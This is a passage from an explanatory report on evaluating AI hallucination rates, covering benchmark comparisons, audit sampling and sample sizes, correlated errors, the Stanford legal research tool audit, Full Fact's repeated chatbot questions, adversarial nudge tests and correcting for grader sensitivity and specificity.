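| FACTS, recall without search (higher is better) | 76.4 | 55.8 | 30.6 |
| FACTS, questions with search (higher is better) | 83.8 | 77.7 | 73.2 |
| FACTS Grounding (higher is better) | 69.0 | 69.6 | 62.1 |
| HalluHard, no search (lower is better) | 61.9 | 64.8 | 60.0 |

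GPT-5's HalluHard figure is for its reasoning mode, and without reasoning it was 71.8%. Opus 4.5 comes last on all three FACTS tests, by at least 25 points on recall, but has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models on HalluHard.

Abstention is probably part of the explanation. The recall score counts correct answers, so a model that often declines to answer scores low on it, while HalluHard counts only the claims a model makes. Jackson and colleagues found similar abstention in other Claude models. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort.

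Model rankings can also change within one benchmark. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 beats Opus 4.5 by six points without search but trails it by eight with search. A vendor that can choose among benchmarks and settings can therefore often find one where its model leads, so an evaluator should ask for the other results.

### From a benchmark to a product

High scores don't guarantee that a model will do well at a particular company's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capability index, met the standard the group sets for its employees. The test covered work in general rather than hallucination, but a benchmark's hallucination rate may also not hold for a company's own work, for several reasons.

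Benchmark makers choose difficult questions. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers on well-documented topics, even without web browsing. GPT-5 in reasoning mode had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. The two tests also define errors differently, so difficulty doesn't account for the whole gap. A vendor could cite the first figure and a critic the second, but neither would help much in estimating the error rate on a customer's invoices.

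Artificial Analysis tests its questions on models from many companies and keeps the ones that are hard enough. For v1.1 it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It attributes the drop to the changed questions rather than to changes in the models, and warns against comparing scores across versions. Jackson and colleagues also caution that their classification of models as more or less reliable may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

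Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit how precisely it can measure a model's error rate. SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 3% of its reference answers are wrong, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on it for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. At that score, the grader would mark 49 of 1,000 answers wrong, while about 30 of the questions would have a faulty key. If the model gave the true answer to all 30, only 19 of the 49 would be real errors. If it instead gave the same false answer as the key each time, it would have made 79 errors. The true error rate could therefore be between 1.9% and 7.9%, although the lower end is more plausible.

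SimpleQA Verified was created partly to correct faulty answer keys, and Artificial Analysis revised faulty or ambiguous questions for v1.1. HalluHard has no answer key, but errors by its grader can still affect its scores. The grader agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Replacing a grader can also change scores, and they shifted slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded several of its graders in August.

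Models may also have seen the test questions during training, which raises their scores without making them more reliable on anything else. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. For v1.1, it replaced the 600 questions it had published earlier with a new public set and compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

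This comparison is weaker evidence against contamination than it looks, because it dates from the launch, when no model could have had much chance to train on the new public set. It does show that the two sets are about equally hard. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave private tests more weight in its overall index in September 2026 to make the index harder to game, and Google keeps some of the FACTS questions private for the same reason.

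A product may also use a different prompt, different tools or a lower reasoning setting than the benchmark did, and these can change the hallucination rate. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest setting. It did worse at the medium setting than at the low one, however, and for Opus 4.5 the setting made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues publish the rate for each setting, so a customer can look up the one closest to their own.

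Some benchmark scores combine answers from more than one model. When a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included these answers in Fable 5's scores. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. A company that uses Fable 5 without the fallback to Opus 4.8 would need the second kind of score, and on AA-Omniscience the difference in accuracy could be as much as nine percentage points.

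Finally, all five benchmarks grade ordinary text, while the invoice system returns JSON. In AA-Omniscience, a heating value of "25" earns a partial grade, and a model can say in its own words that it is unsure. In a JSON number field, 25 is wrong, and the model cannot abstain unless the schema allows `null`. The five benchmarks were not designed to test structured output, but others were, such as *The Structured Output Benchmark*.

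### Which claims a benchmark can test

Of the five kinds of reliability claim, benchmarks of this type are most useful for two.

| Kind of claim | Can a benchmark refute it? | Can a benchmark support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero errors | Yes, if the product itself makes a confirmed error within the scope of the claim | No |
| A rate below a bound | Only if the questions are like a random sample of the customer's | Only under the same condition, and not for very low rates |
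| Better than a rival | Yes, for the task, settings and versions in the test | Yes, within the same limits |
| Valid format | No, because the answers are free text | No |
| Correct when confident | No, because the scores do not use a confidence score for each answer | No |

A claim of zero errors covers hard questions too, so an error on one is fair evidence against it. A single invented case in CoCounsel's answers to HalluHard's legal questions would have refuted Casetext's promise, however obscure the question. A bad score for the language model inside CoCounsel would not have refuted it, because CoCounsel added its own search and could decline to answer.

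Benchmarks are best for comparing models, since every model gets the same questions and the same grader. The difficulty of the questions matters less in a comparison, although it can still favour one model over another. If vLex's Vincent AI beat a rival on HalluHard's legal questions, that would not show that it was also better at summarizing a contract, and a lead of a point or two would show very little.

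Customers care most about claims about error rates, and benchmarks are poor evidence for them. Suppose a vendor claims that a product built on Fable 5.1 gets fewer than 1% of invoice fields wrong. Fable 5.1's 22% on questions that Artificial Analysis chose for their difficulty does not contradict that claim. A near-perfect benchmark score would not confirm it either, because a model can answer questions about coal coke correctly and still mistake a subtotal for a total. AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions are also far too few to support a claim like Pieces' 1 in 100,000, even if a model made no errors on them. The error rate for the invoice system has to come from invoices that the company actually receives.

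## Sampling outputs for an audit

A company could find the error rate of its invoice system by checking every invoice by hand, but that would defeat much of the purpose of automating the work. An audit instead grades a sample of outputs and uses it to estimate the overall error rate. The reliability of that estimate depends first on how the evaluator chose the sample, and then on its size.

### Drawing the sample

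The evaluator first defines the population, which is all the outputs that the claim covers. For the invoice system, this could be the results for every invoice it received in October 2026. The population has to include invoices for which the system returned `null` or failed, because otherwise the evaluator can't calculate coverage. The company also has to keep each invoice with its output, since a grader can't check a total without seeing the invoice.

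A program then picks invoices at random from the log, giving each the same chance. More convenient samples tend to mislead. A vendor's demonstration files are usually clean, a folder of customer complaints contains only errors that somebody noticed, and the first 300 invoices of a month may come from a few suppliers who all bill on the first.

A purely random sample may contain few of the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose that 9,000 of October's 10,000 invoices are digital files and 1,000 are scans of paper. A random sample of 600 would include only about 60 scans. The evaluator can instead draw 300 of each and correct for the imbalance afterwards. If 3 of the digital invoices (1%) and 30 of the scans (10%) contain an error, each rate counts in proportion to its share of the population:

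```
0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
```

Dividing all 33 errors by all 600 invoices would give 5.5%, nearly three times too high.

The evaluator should fix the plan before seeing any outputs, including the sample size, the definition of an error and the treatment of abstentions. Otherwise a vendor can keep trying until it gets a good result. If 1% of invoices contain an error, an audit of 299 invoices has about a 5% chance of finding none. A vendor that runs ten such audits and publishes only the best has about a 40% chance of publishing one that found no errors. Researchers guard against this by preregistering, or filing the plan with a public registry before the test.

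### When an audit finds no errors

Suppose the audit is honest and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a clean audit would be rarer still at any higher rate:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Solving for n gives the number of outputs an evaluator has to check to support a claim. The last column is for an evaluator who decides in advance to tolerate one error.

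| Claimed maximum error rate | Outputs needed, no errors | Outputs needed, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

The evaluator has to choose the sample size before the audit begins. Extending the audit to 473 outputs only after finding one error in the first 299 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass that two-stage audit 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

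To pass reliably, a system also has to be much better than the claim. One with a true error rate of 0.5% satisfies a claim of "under 1%", but it would produce 299 outputs without an error only 22% of the time. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. A failed audit of this kind therefore doesn't refute the claim, and the vendor may need a larger sample.

The last row of the table applies to Pieces Technologies, which advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. If the rate is per summary, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors to support the claim. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. The company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so such an audit is possible in principle, but a hospital could not do it before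 buying the product. An audit of 3,000 summaries is more realistic, and finding no severe errors would support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Statements in the same summary are not independent, so if the rate is per statement, 15,000 summaries of 20 statements each cannot be treated as 300,000 independent statements.

### Errors that occur together

Errors often cluster. A blurred scan can spoil every field on the page, and a model that misreads one invoice from a supplier will probably misread the next, because the layout is the same. Checking the twentieth field of a document therefore adds less information than checking the first field of a new one.

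Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of fields checked per document (m) and the correlation between errors in the same document (ρ). The correlation is 0 if errors in one field are unrelated to errors in the others, and 1 if each document's fields are either all correct or all wrong.

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size = fields checked / design effect
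```

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 fields, 20 from each of 50 documents, and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 fields carry the information of about 208 independent ones. If none is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.4%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent fields would give. Spreading the same work over more documents helps a lot:

| Documents | Fields from each | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no errors |
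|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 200 | 5 | 556 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With the same correlation, an audit of Pieces' statements would need about 72,000 summaries instead of 15,000.

An audit that finds no errors provides no way to estimate the correlation, so the evaluator has to take it from an earlier audit or assume a value. The most cautious assumption is a correlation of 1, which treats the 50 documents as 50 observations and gives a bound of 5.8%.

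*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider class of questions they represent. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each, the 1,000 answers are strong evidence about those 100 questions but much weaker evidence about the wider class, because they still cover only 100 questions. NIST notes that evaluators often report the plain average of the scores without specifying which kind of accuracy they mean.

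Keller and colleagues examine generalized linear mixed models as an alternative to the plain average. These regressions give each question its own difficulty, treated as a random draw from a distribution. They can estimate how much of the variation in the results comes from the questions, and which questions are hardest. An evaluator could use the same method for invoices, with documents in place of questions. The method only helps if the audit finds some errors, so an audit that finds none still depends on an assumed correlation.

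### Stanford's audit of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?* (spring 2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues reported what they called the first preregistered evaluation of AI legal research tools. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tools have changed since, so the results are out of date, but few audits of commercial products have documented their methods so fully.

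The team wrote or collected 202 queries. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Of the rest, 30 were about simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the queries on 22 March 2024 and disclosed that it had tried one beforehand and reworded a few afterward. Researchers pasted each query into a new conversation by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access. For comparison, they also ran the queries on GPT-4 without a search tool.

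An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. An answer was incomplete if it declined the question or gave no citation for its key claims. Three people with legal training graded all the answers, and a fourth person who re-graded 48 of them agreed with the original grades on 85.4%. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

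| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 across the full set of queries. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it left most queries without a complete answer. With 202 queries, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI's 17% and six or seven for Westlaw's 33%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Westlaw's longer answers may explain part of it. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for errors.

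Checking only that the links led to real cases would have missed many of the errors. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case decided by a different judge. Westlaw generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

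The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had quoted a company executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without saying that it was about the untested Westlaw product. The objection was fair, but Magesh and colleagues reported that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The company granted access after the first version appeared, and the team ran the same queries on the Westlaw product in late May. Although it was supposed to outperform Ask Practical Law AI, it hallucinated nearly twice as often, while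 also giving twice as many accurate answers.

LexisNexis had meanwhile promoted the first version of the study in *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*. In the full headline, it claimed that its product's accuracy rate was more than three times that of Thomson Reuters' product. Compared with Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, the rate is only about one and a half times as high.

Thomson Reuters then replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported. Both this figure and Stanford's 42% could be right, because they refer to different populations of questions. Suppose both sides define accuracy the same way and Westlaw answers every easier question correctly. For overall accuracy to reach 90%, no more than about 17% of customers' questions could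 be as hard as Stanford's. Only Thomson Reuters has the logs to check this.

A law librarian's post on Geek Law Blog, *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, also criticized the choice of queries, objecting that the prompts often contained false statements and that the researchers had designed them to challenge the tools. Only 22 of the 202 queries had a false premise, and accuracy was highest on those. But Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions on purpose, and they do not present their rates as estimates for all legal queries. Their audit is therefore strong evidence against claims that the tools had eliminated hallucinations, but weak evidence about how often a typical customer received one.

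The study also went out of date almost immediately. The researchers noticed answers changing during their tests, and LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after they finished testing the first. The peer-reviewed version of the study did not appear until 2025. The HalluHard benchmark's results on legal questions are newer, but they come from general models without a legal publisher's database, so they can't replace a new audit of Lexis or Westlaw.

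### Full Fact's repeated questions

The Stanford team asked each query once per tool. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested what happens when someone asks again.

Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters put neutral questions about viral claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards. Three of the models accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and all three answered correctly once the fact check was online. Other errors persisted or were replaced by new ones. Grok withdrew a quotation it had invented and attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. Full Fact did not publish the total number of answers it graded, so an error rate can't be calculated.

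OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The point about versions is reasonable, and Full Fact acknowledges that it can't tell which version people are using in the apps. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact contacted the company, when the chatbot could find published fact checks.

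The charity followed this in October 2026 with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a more systematic benchmark. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day, then graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, since a Turkish news story from the same week, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names those five. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The graders assessed factual accuracy, use of sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

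Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The most common faults were subtler than outright invention. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Repeating the questions also exposed a few clear inconsistencies, and one chatbot stopped answering coherently.

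Such changes affect what an evaluator can conclude from a single test. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 60 days out of 70. An evaluator who asks it once has an 86% chance of recording the chatbot as reliable on that question, with no sign of the other ten days. A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem when estimating the overall error rate, because it includes good and bad days in their true proportions. The evaluator still has to repeat questions to find out which ones get unstable answers.

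Repeating questions does not make up for having few of them. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions come to 1,540 answers per chatbot. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the design effect is 35.5, and the 1,540 answers give about as much information as 43 independent ones. Because Full Fact chose the questions for their public importance, the results also don't describe everything people ask chatbots.

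If an evaluator asks a question once a day and the answer changes, the cause could be the model's random sampling, an update, or a new page in the search results. The evaluator can separate random sampling from the other two causes by asking each question several times within the same hour. If the answers vary as much within the hour as they do between days, random sampling is probably enough to explain the changes.

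### Adversarial tests

Tests designed to make a system fail are useful for finding weaknesses, but their results don't belong in an estimate of how often it errs in ordinary use.

HAUNT (Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial) is a framework from a team led by the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). In the test described in RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a chatbot first generates true and false statements about a film or novel, then judges whether each is true, and finally responds to a user who pushes a falsehood. One nudge was "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?", which the researchers also used for films with no such scene. They asked five chatbots more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 popular novels.

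Every chatbot sometimes misjudged whether its own statements were true. Claude resisted the nudges best, ChatGPT and Grok were in the middle, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time. When the researchers pressed the Hitler question a second time, agreement with the false claim rose by 28%. The method is easy to repeat because it needs no human-written answer key, but it measures consistency more directly than truth, so a chatbot that consistently affirmed a nonexistent scene could pass.

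"Nearly half the time" applies only to conversations in which a user pushes a falsehood. If 2% of real conversations are like this and the chatbot accepts the falsehood in half of them, they add about one percentage point to the overall error rate. If an evaluator adds such conversations to a random sample without reweighting them, the measured error rate will depend heavily on how many were added.

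A test's outcome also depends on how persistently the tester challenges the model. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (November 2026) reported on a study backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model gave up correct answers after users objected. In the Stanford audit, by contrast, Lexis+ AI, the Westlaw tool and GPT-4 often corrected a false premise, but those queries each contained a single mistake and the testers did not insist on it afterwards.

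For the invoice system, an adversarial set might include invoices whose subtotal is in larger type than the total, or whose covering email gives a false date. The company should report failures on these separately, as a list of known weaknesses. To learn how much these weaknesses matter, it has to check the logs to see how often such invoices arrive.

### When an audit expires

An audit covers one system and one population, and both change. A new model version is the most obvious reason to repeat the audit, and users can't assume that a newer version is safer. RIT notes that in the HAUNT tests, the latest version of a model was not always the least vulnerable to nudges. Changing the prompt or the schema also creates a new system, even if the model stays the same. If the developer removes `null` from the permitted values for the date, the old error rate for dates no longer applies.

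The overall error rate can change with the inputs, even if the software stays the same. In the example of digital and scanned invoices, the rate was 1.9% because scans made up a tenth of the total. If the company takes on older suppliers and the share of scans rises to 30%, the rate becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. The evaluator can calculate this without grading more outputs, as long as the error rate for each type has not changed. A type of invoice that was not in the first audit, such as one in another language, needs its own sample.

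Before a planned change, the company can run the old and new versions on the same random sample of recent invoices. Identical outputs are either both right or both wrong, so a grader who only wants to know which version is better can check just the invoices on which the outputs differ. Running the old version twice on the same invoices shows how many differences arise from randomness in the model's output alone.

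An AI system can change without notice, so it needs continuous checks. NIST's March 2026 report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in use as well as test them before release. How often to check depends on how many errors the company can tolerate before it notices a problem. Suppose the invoice system has shown no errors, and then an update raises its error rate to 5% of invoices. At 10,000 invoices a month, a quarterly audit could let about 1,500 faulty records through before anyone looked. If the company instead checks 75 random invoices every week, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one error in the first full week, after about 125 faulty records.

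Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 1%, a weekly check of 75 invoices has a 53% chance of finding an error. But four weeks without an error cover 300 invoices, enough to support a claim that the rate was under 1% for that month. A reasonable routine for the invoice system would be to check 75 invoices a week and do a full audit after any change to the model, prompt or schema. A company with fewer invoices, or one where a single wrong payment would be serious, should check a larger share of them.

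## Grading outputs and correcting for grading errors

The audit calculations above assume that every grade is right, but graders make mistakes. When a system rarely errs, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real errors. So an evaluator needs to know how often the grader flags correct outputs and how often it misses real errors.

### Splitting an answer into statements

A person or program can grade an invoice total by comparing that one number with the invoice. A legal answer or patient summary makes many claims, so graders usually split it into statements that each make one claim. They look for evidence on each statement, then label the statement as supported, contradicted or not verifiable.

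*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) graded summaries of hospital stays this way, using the patient's own records as evidence. One summary written by a language model described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. His records confirmed the summary's claim that he had chronic lung disease. The summary attributed his breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, staff had inserted it for a procedure. It also listed vomiting among his symptoms, but the grader found no mention of vomiting in the records.

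The method goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked models for short biographies and checked each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. Whole sentences were too coarse to grade because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), released with the LongFact test, replaced Wikipedia with Google. It runs five searches for each statement and uses the snippets on the results page to decide whether the statement is supported.

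The newer HalluHard grader from Fan and colleagues uses the full text of cited sources where it can, and stops searching once it has enough evidence. *EAVer* (2026) groups related statements, searches only when the model's confidence is low, and reuses the evidence it finds. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built the *DeepFact* (2026) grader for long research reports. It reads the whole report before judging a sentence, and on their own benchmark it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE.

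### Mistakes at each step

Splitting can introduce errors. One summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The splitter produced the statement that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't detect. A statement may also lose its context. *TriQua* (2026) checks for this by looking for words such as "she" or "the study" that a reader can't interpret without the source text. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns against treating examples and hypotheticals as factual claims, because doing so penalizes a model unfairly.

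The splitter also determines the denominator of the error rate. An answer with one false claim has an error rate of 10% if the splitter divides it into ten claims and 5% if it divides it into twenty, so error rates from two audits are comparable only if both audits split answers the same way.

A search can miss evidence that exists. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited a physics review as discussing an effect, but SAFE found only a general description of the article and marked the claim unsupported. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used a grader that checked each sentence against five short passages. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the statements the grader rejected were true hallucinations. Some sources are behind a paywall or offline, and *DEER* (2025) labels these separately so that they don't count against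 the model.

Even with the right evidence, graders differ in how strict they are. Fan and colleagues' grader rejected a citation because the article ended on page 645 and the model had written 644, but a human grader accepted it. Distinguishing a contradicted statement from an unverifiable one is also difficult. When Chung and colleagues merged these two labels, their grader's agreement with clinicians on human-written summaries rose by 10 to 15%.

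### Code and human experts

A few lines of code are the best grader when a reference answer exists and has only one correct form. They're free, give the same result every time, and never confuse 540 with 560. Exact matching works for the invoice system's dates and totals once the code has put them in a standard format. It works badly for free text, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that exact matching misses many correct answers from language models.

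People can grade free text, but they are slow and often disagree. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed about ten hours for some 120 claims. In the VeriFact study, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, with three clinicians grading each. They agreed 88.5% of the time on single-claim statements from model-written summaries, but agreement fell to 34.0% where at least one clinician chose "not supported". Part of that drop is automatic, because the selection leaves out every statement that all three considered supported, but clinicians still seldom agreed unanimously on an error.

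Agreement between annotators depends heavily on how much judgement the task requires. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who compared outputs with verified answers reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a 50-sample check in which kappa was 0.88 for currency amounts and 0.45 for claims that the text only implied. Experts checking news claims for *NewsBench* (2026) reached only 0.39 on a similar measure. They mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed on how strictly to apply the standard, for example, how many countries count as "most states".

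Written rules help annotators agree. In *FECT* (2025), which graded claims about customer service calls, a guideline for breaking claims down raised agreement between two annotators (kappa) from 0.28 to 0.58.

Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. Huang and colleagues tested for such mistakes by hiding claims with known answers among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have caught between 51% and 76% of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence that a model grader had submitted against existing labels.

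### How model graders compare with people

A model grader needs a source to check statements against. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT grade InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it rated 82.1% of the statements as supported, while human graders rated 42.5% as supported. When given passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT rated 47.6% as supported.

Several studies have compared model graders with human graders on the same outputs. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *CrossHallu* (2026) used factual questions in English and Arabic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) graded answers against a known correct answer and a known incorrect one.

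| Study | Items compared | People agree with each other | Grader agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, research claims | about 120 | 92.5% | 87.9% |
| Fan and colleagues, same claims graded by SAFE | about 120 | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 | 94.5% | 87.0% and 89.5% |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | 235 | 95.7% | 86.0% and 90.2% |
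| *CrossHallu* | 180 | not given | 91.1% |

Where a row has two figures, each compares the grader with a different person. The graders usually come within ten points of human agreement, but the samples are small. For CrossHallu, the 95% interval runs from 86.7% to 95.0%. Weaker graders do much worse. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared grades on 330 answers and found that strict agreement with a human annotator was 50.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 68.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

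A useless grader can also have a high rate of agreement with human graders. If 2.6% of outputs are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with a human grader who makes no mistakes 97.4% of the time. An evaluator needs to know both the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of correct outputs it passes.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) published enough detail to calculate its grader's sensitivity and specificity. It had GPT-4o grade answers about Korean fire-safety law against official answers. The grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It flagged 96.8% of the wrong answers (sensitivity) and passed 85.0% of the correct ones (specificity). It often failed correct answers for including details that the official answer left out, so it flagged 37.9% of all answers when only 28.0% were wrong. The BLUEX v2 grader, by contrast,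 was slightly lenient.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Some of a grader's flags are real errors and the rest are false alarms:

```
flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Suppose a model grader checks 10,000 of the invoice system's outputs and flags 6% of them. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 96%. The estimate is then:

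```
(0.06 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.76 = 2.6%
```

Of the 10,000 outputs, about 263 are wrong, and the grader flags 210 of them. It also flags about 390 of the 9,737 correct outputs, so nearly two-thirds of its 600 flags are false alarms.

The same grader would flag 4% of a perfect system's outputs, so a vendor that reported the flagged rate as its error rate could never show a rate much below 4%. The flagged rate is higher than the true error rate when the true rate is below about 17%, and lower when the true rate is above that.

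A grader that is more accurate on individual statements can still produce a less accurate overall score. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual statements better than a smaller grader did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported statements, which raised the overall score. The smaller grader's mistakes largely cancelled out. For biographies written by ChatGPT, the score was 65.1% with ChatGPT as the grader, 58.7% with the smaller grader, and 58.3% with human graders.

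The correction also matters when the grader flags nothing. With zero flags in 1,000 outputs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3%, but that is a bound on the flagged rate. If the grader catches only 80% of errors, the bound on the true error rate is 0.3% / 0.8 = 0.375%. False alarms could only have added flags, so the bound holds whatever the specificity is. (A grader with 96% specificity would have flagged about 40 of the 1,000, so zero flags would mean that its specificity on these outputs was much higher.)

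This bound is only as reliable as the sensitivity figure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human readers confirmed 23 defects in them. The language model that scored the conversations had often detected such problems, but the company had not connected its scores to the gate. When sensitivity is near zero, an absence of flags gives no useful bound.

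### Uncertainty about the grader

An evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also graded, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the result. For an estimated error rate r and a flagged rate f among n outputs, the variance is approximately:

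```
[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/C + r² × sens(1 − sens)/W ] / (sens + spec − 1)²
```

C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the human-graded set. With a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues add for small samples, the 95% intervals for the invoice example are:

| How well the evaluator knows the grader | Interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity treated as exact | 2.0% to 3.2% |
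| Estimated from 100 wrong and 1,000 correct outputs | 0.8% to 4.3% |
| Estimated from 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs | 0% to 6.7% |

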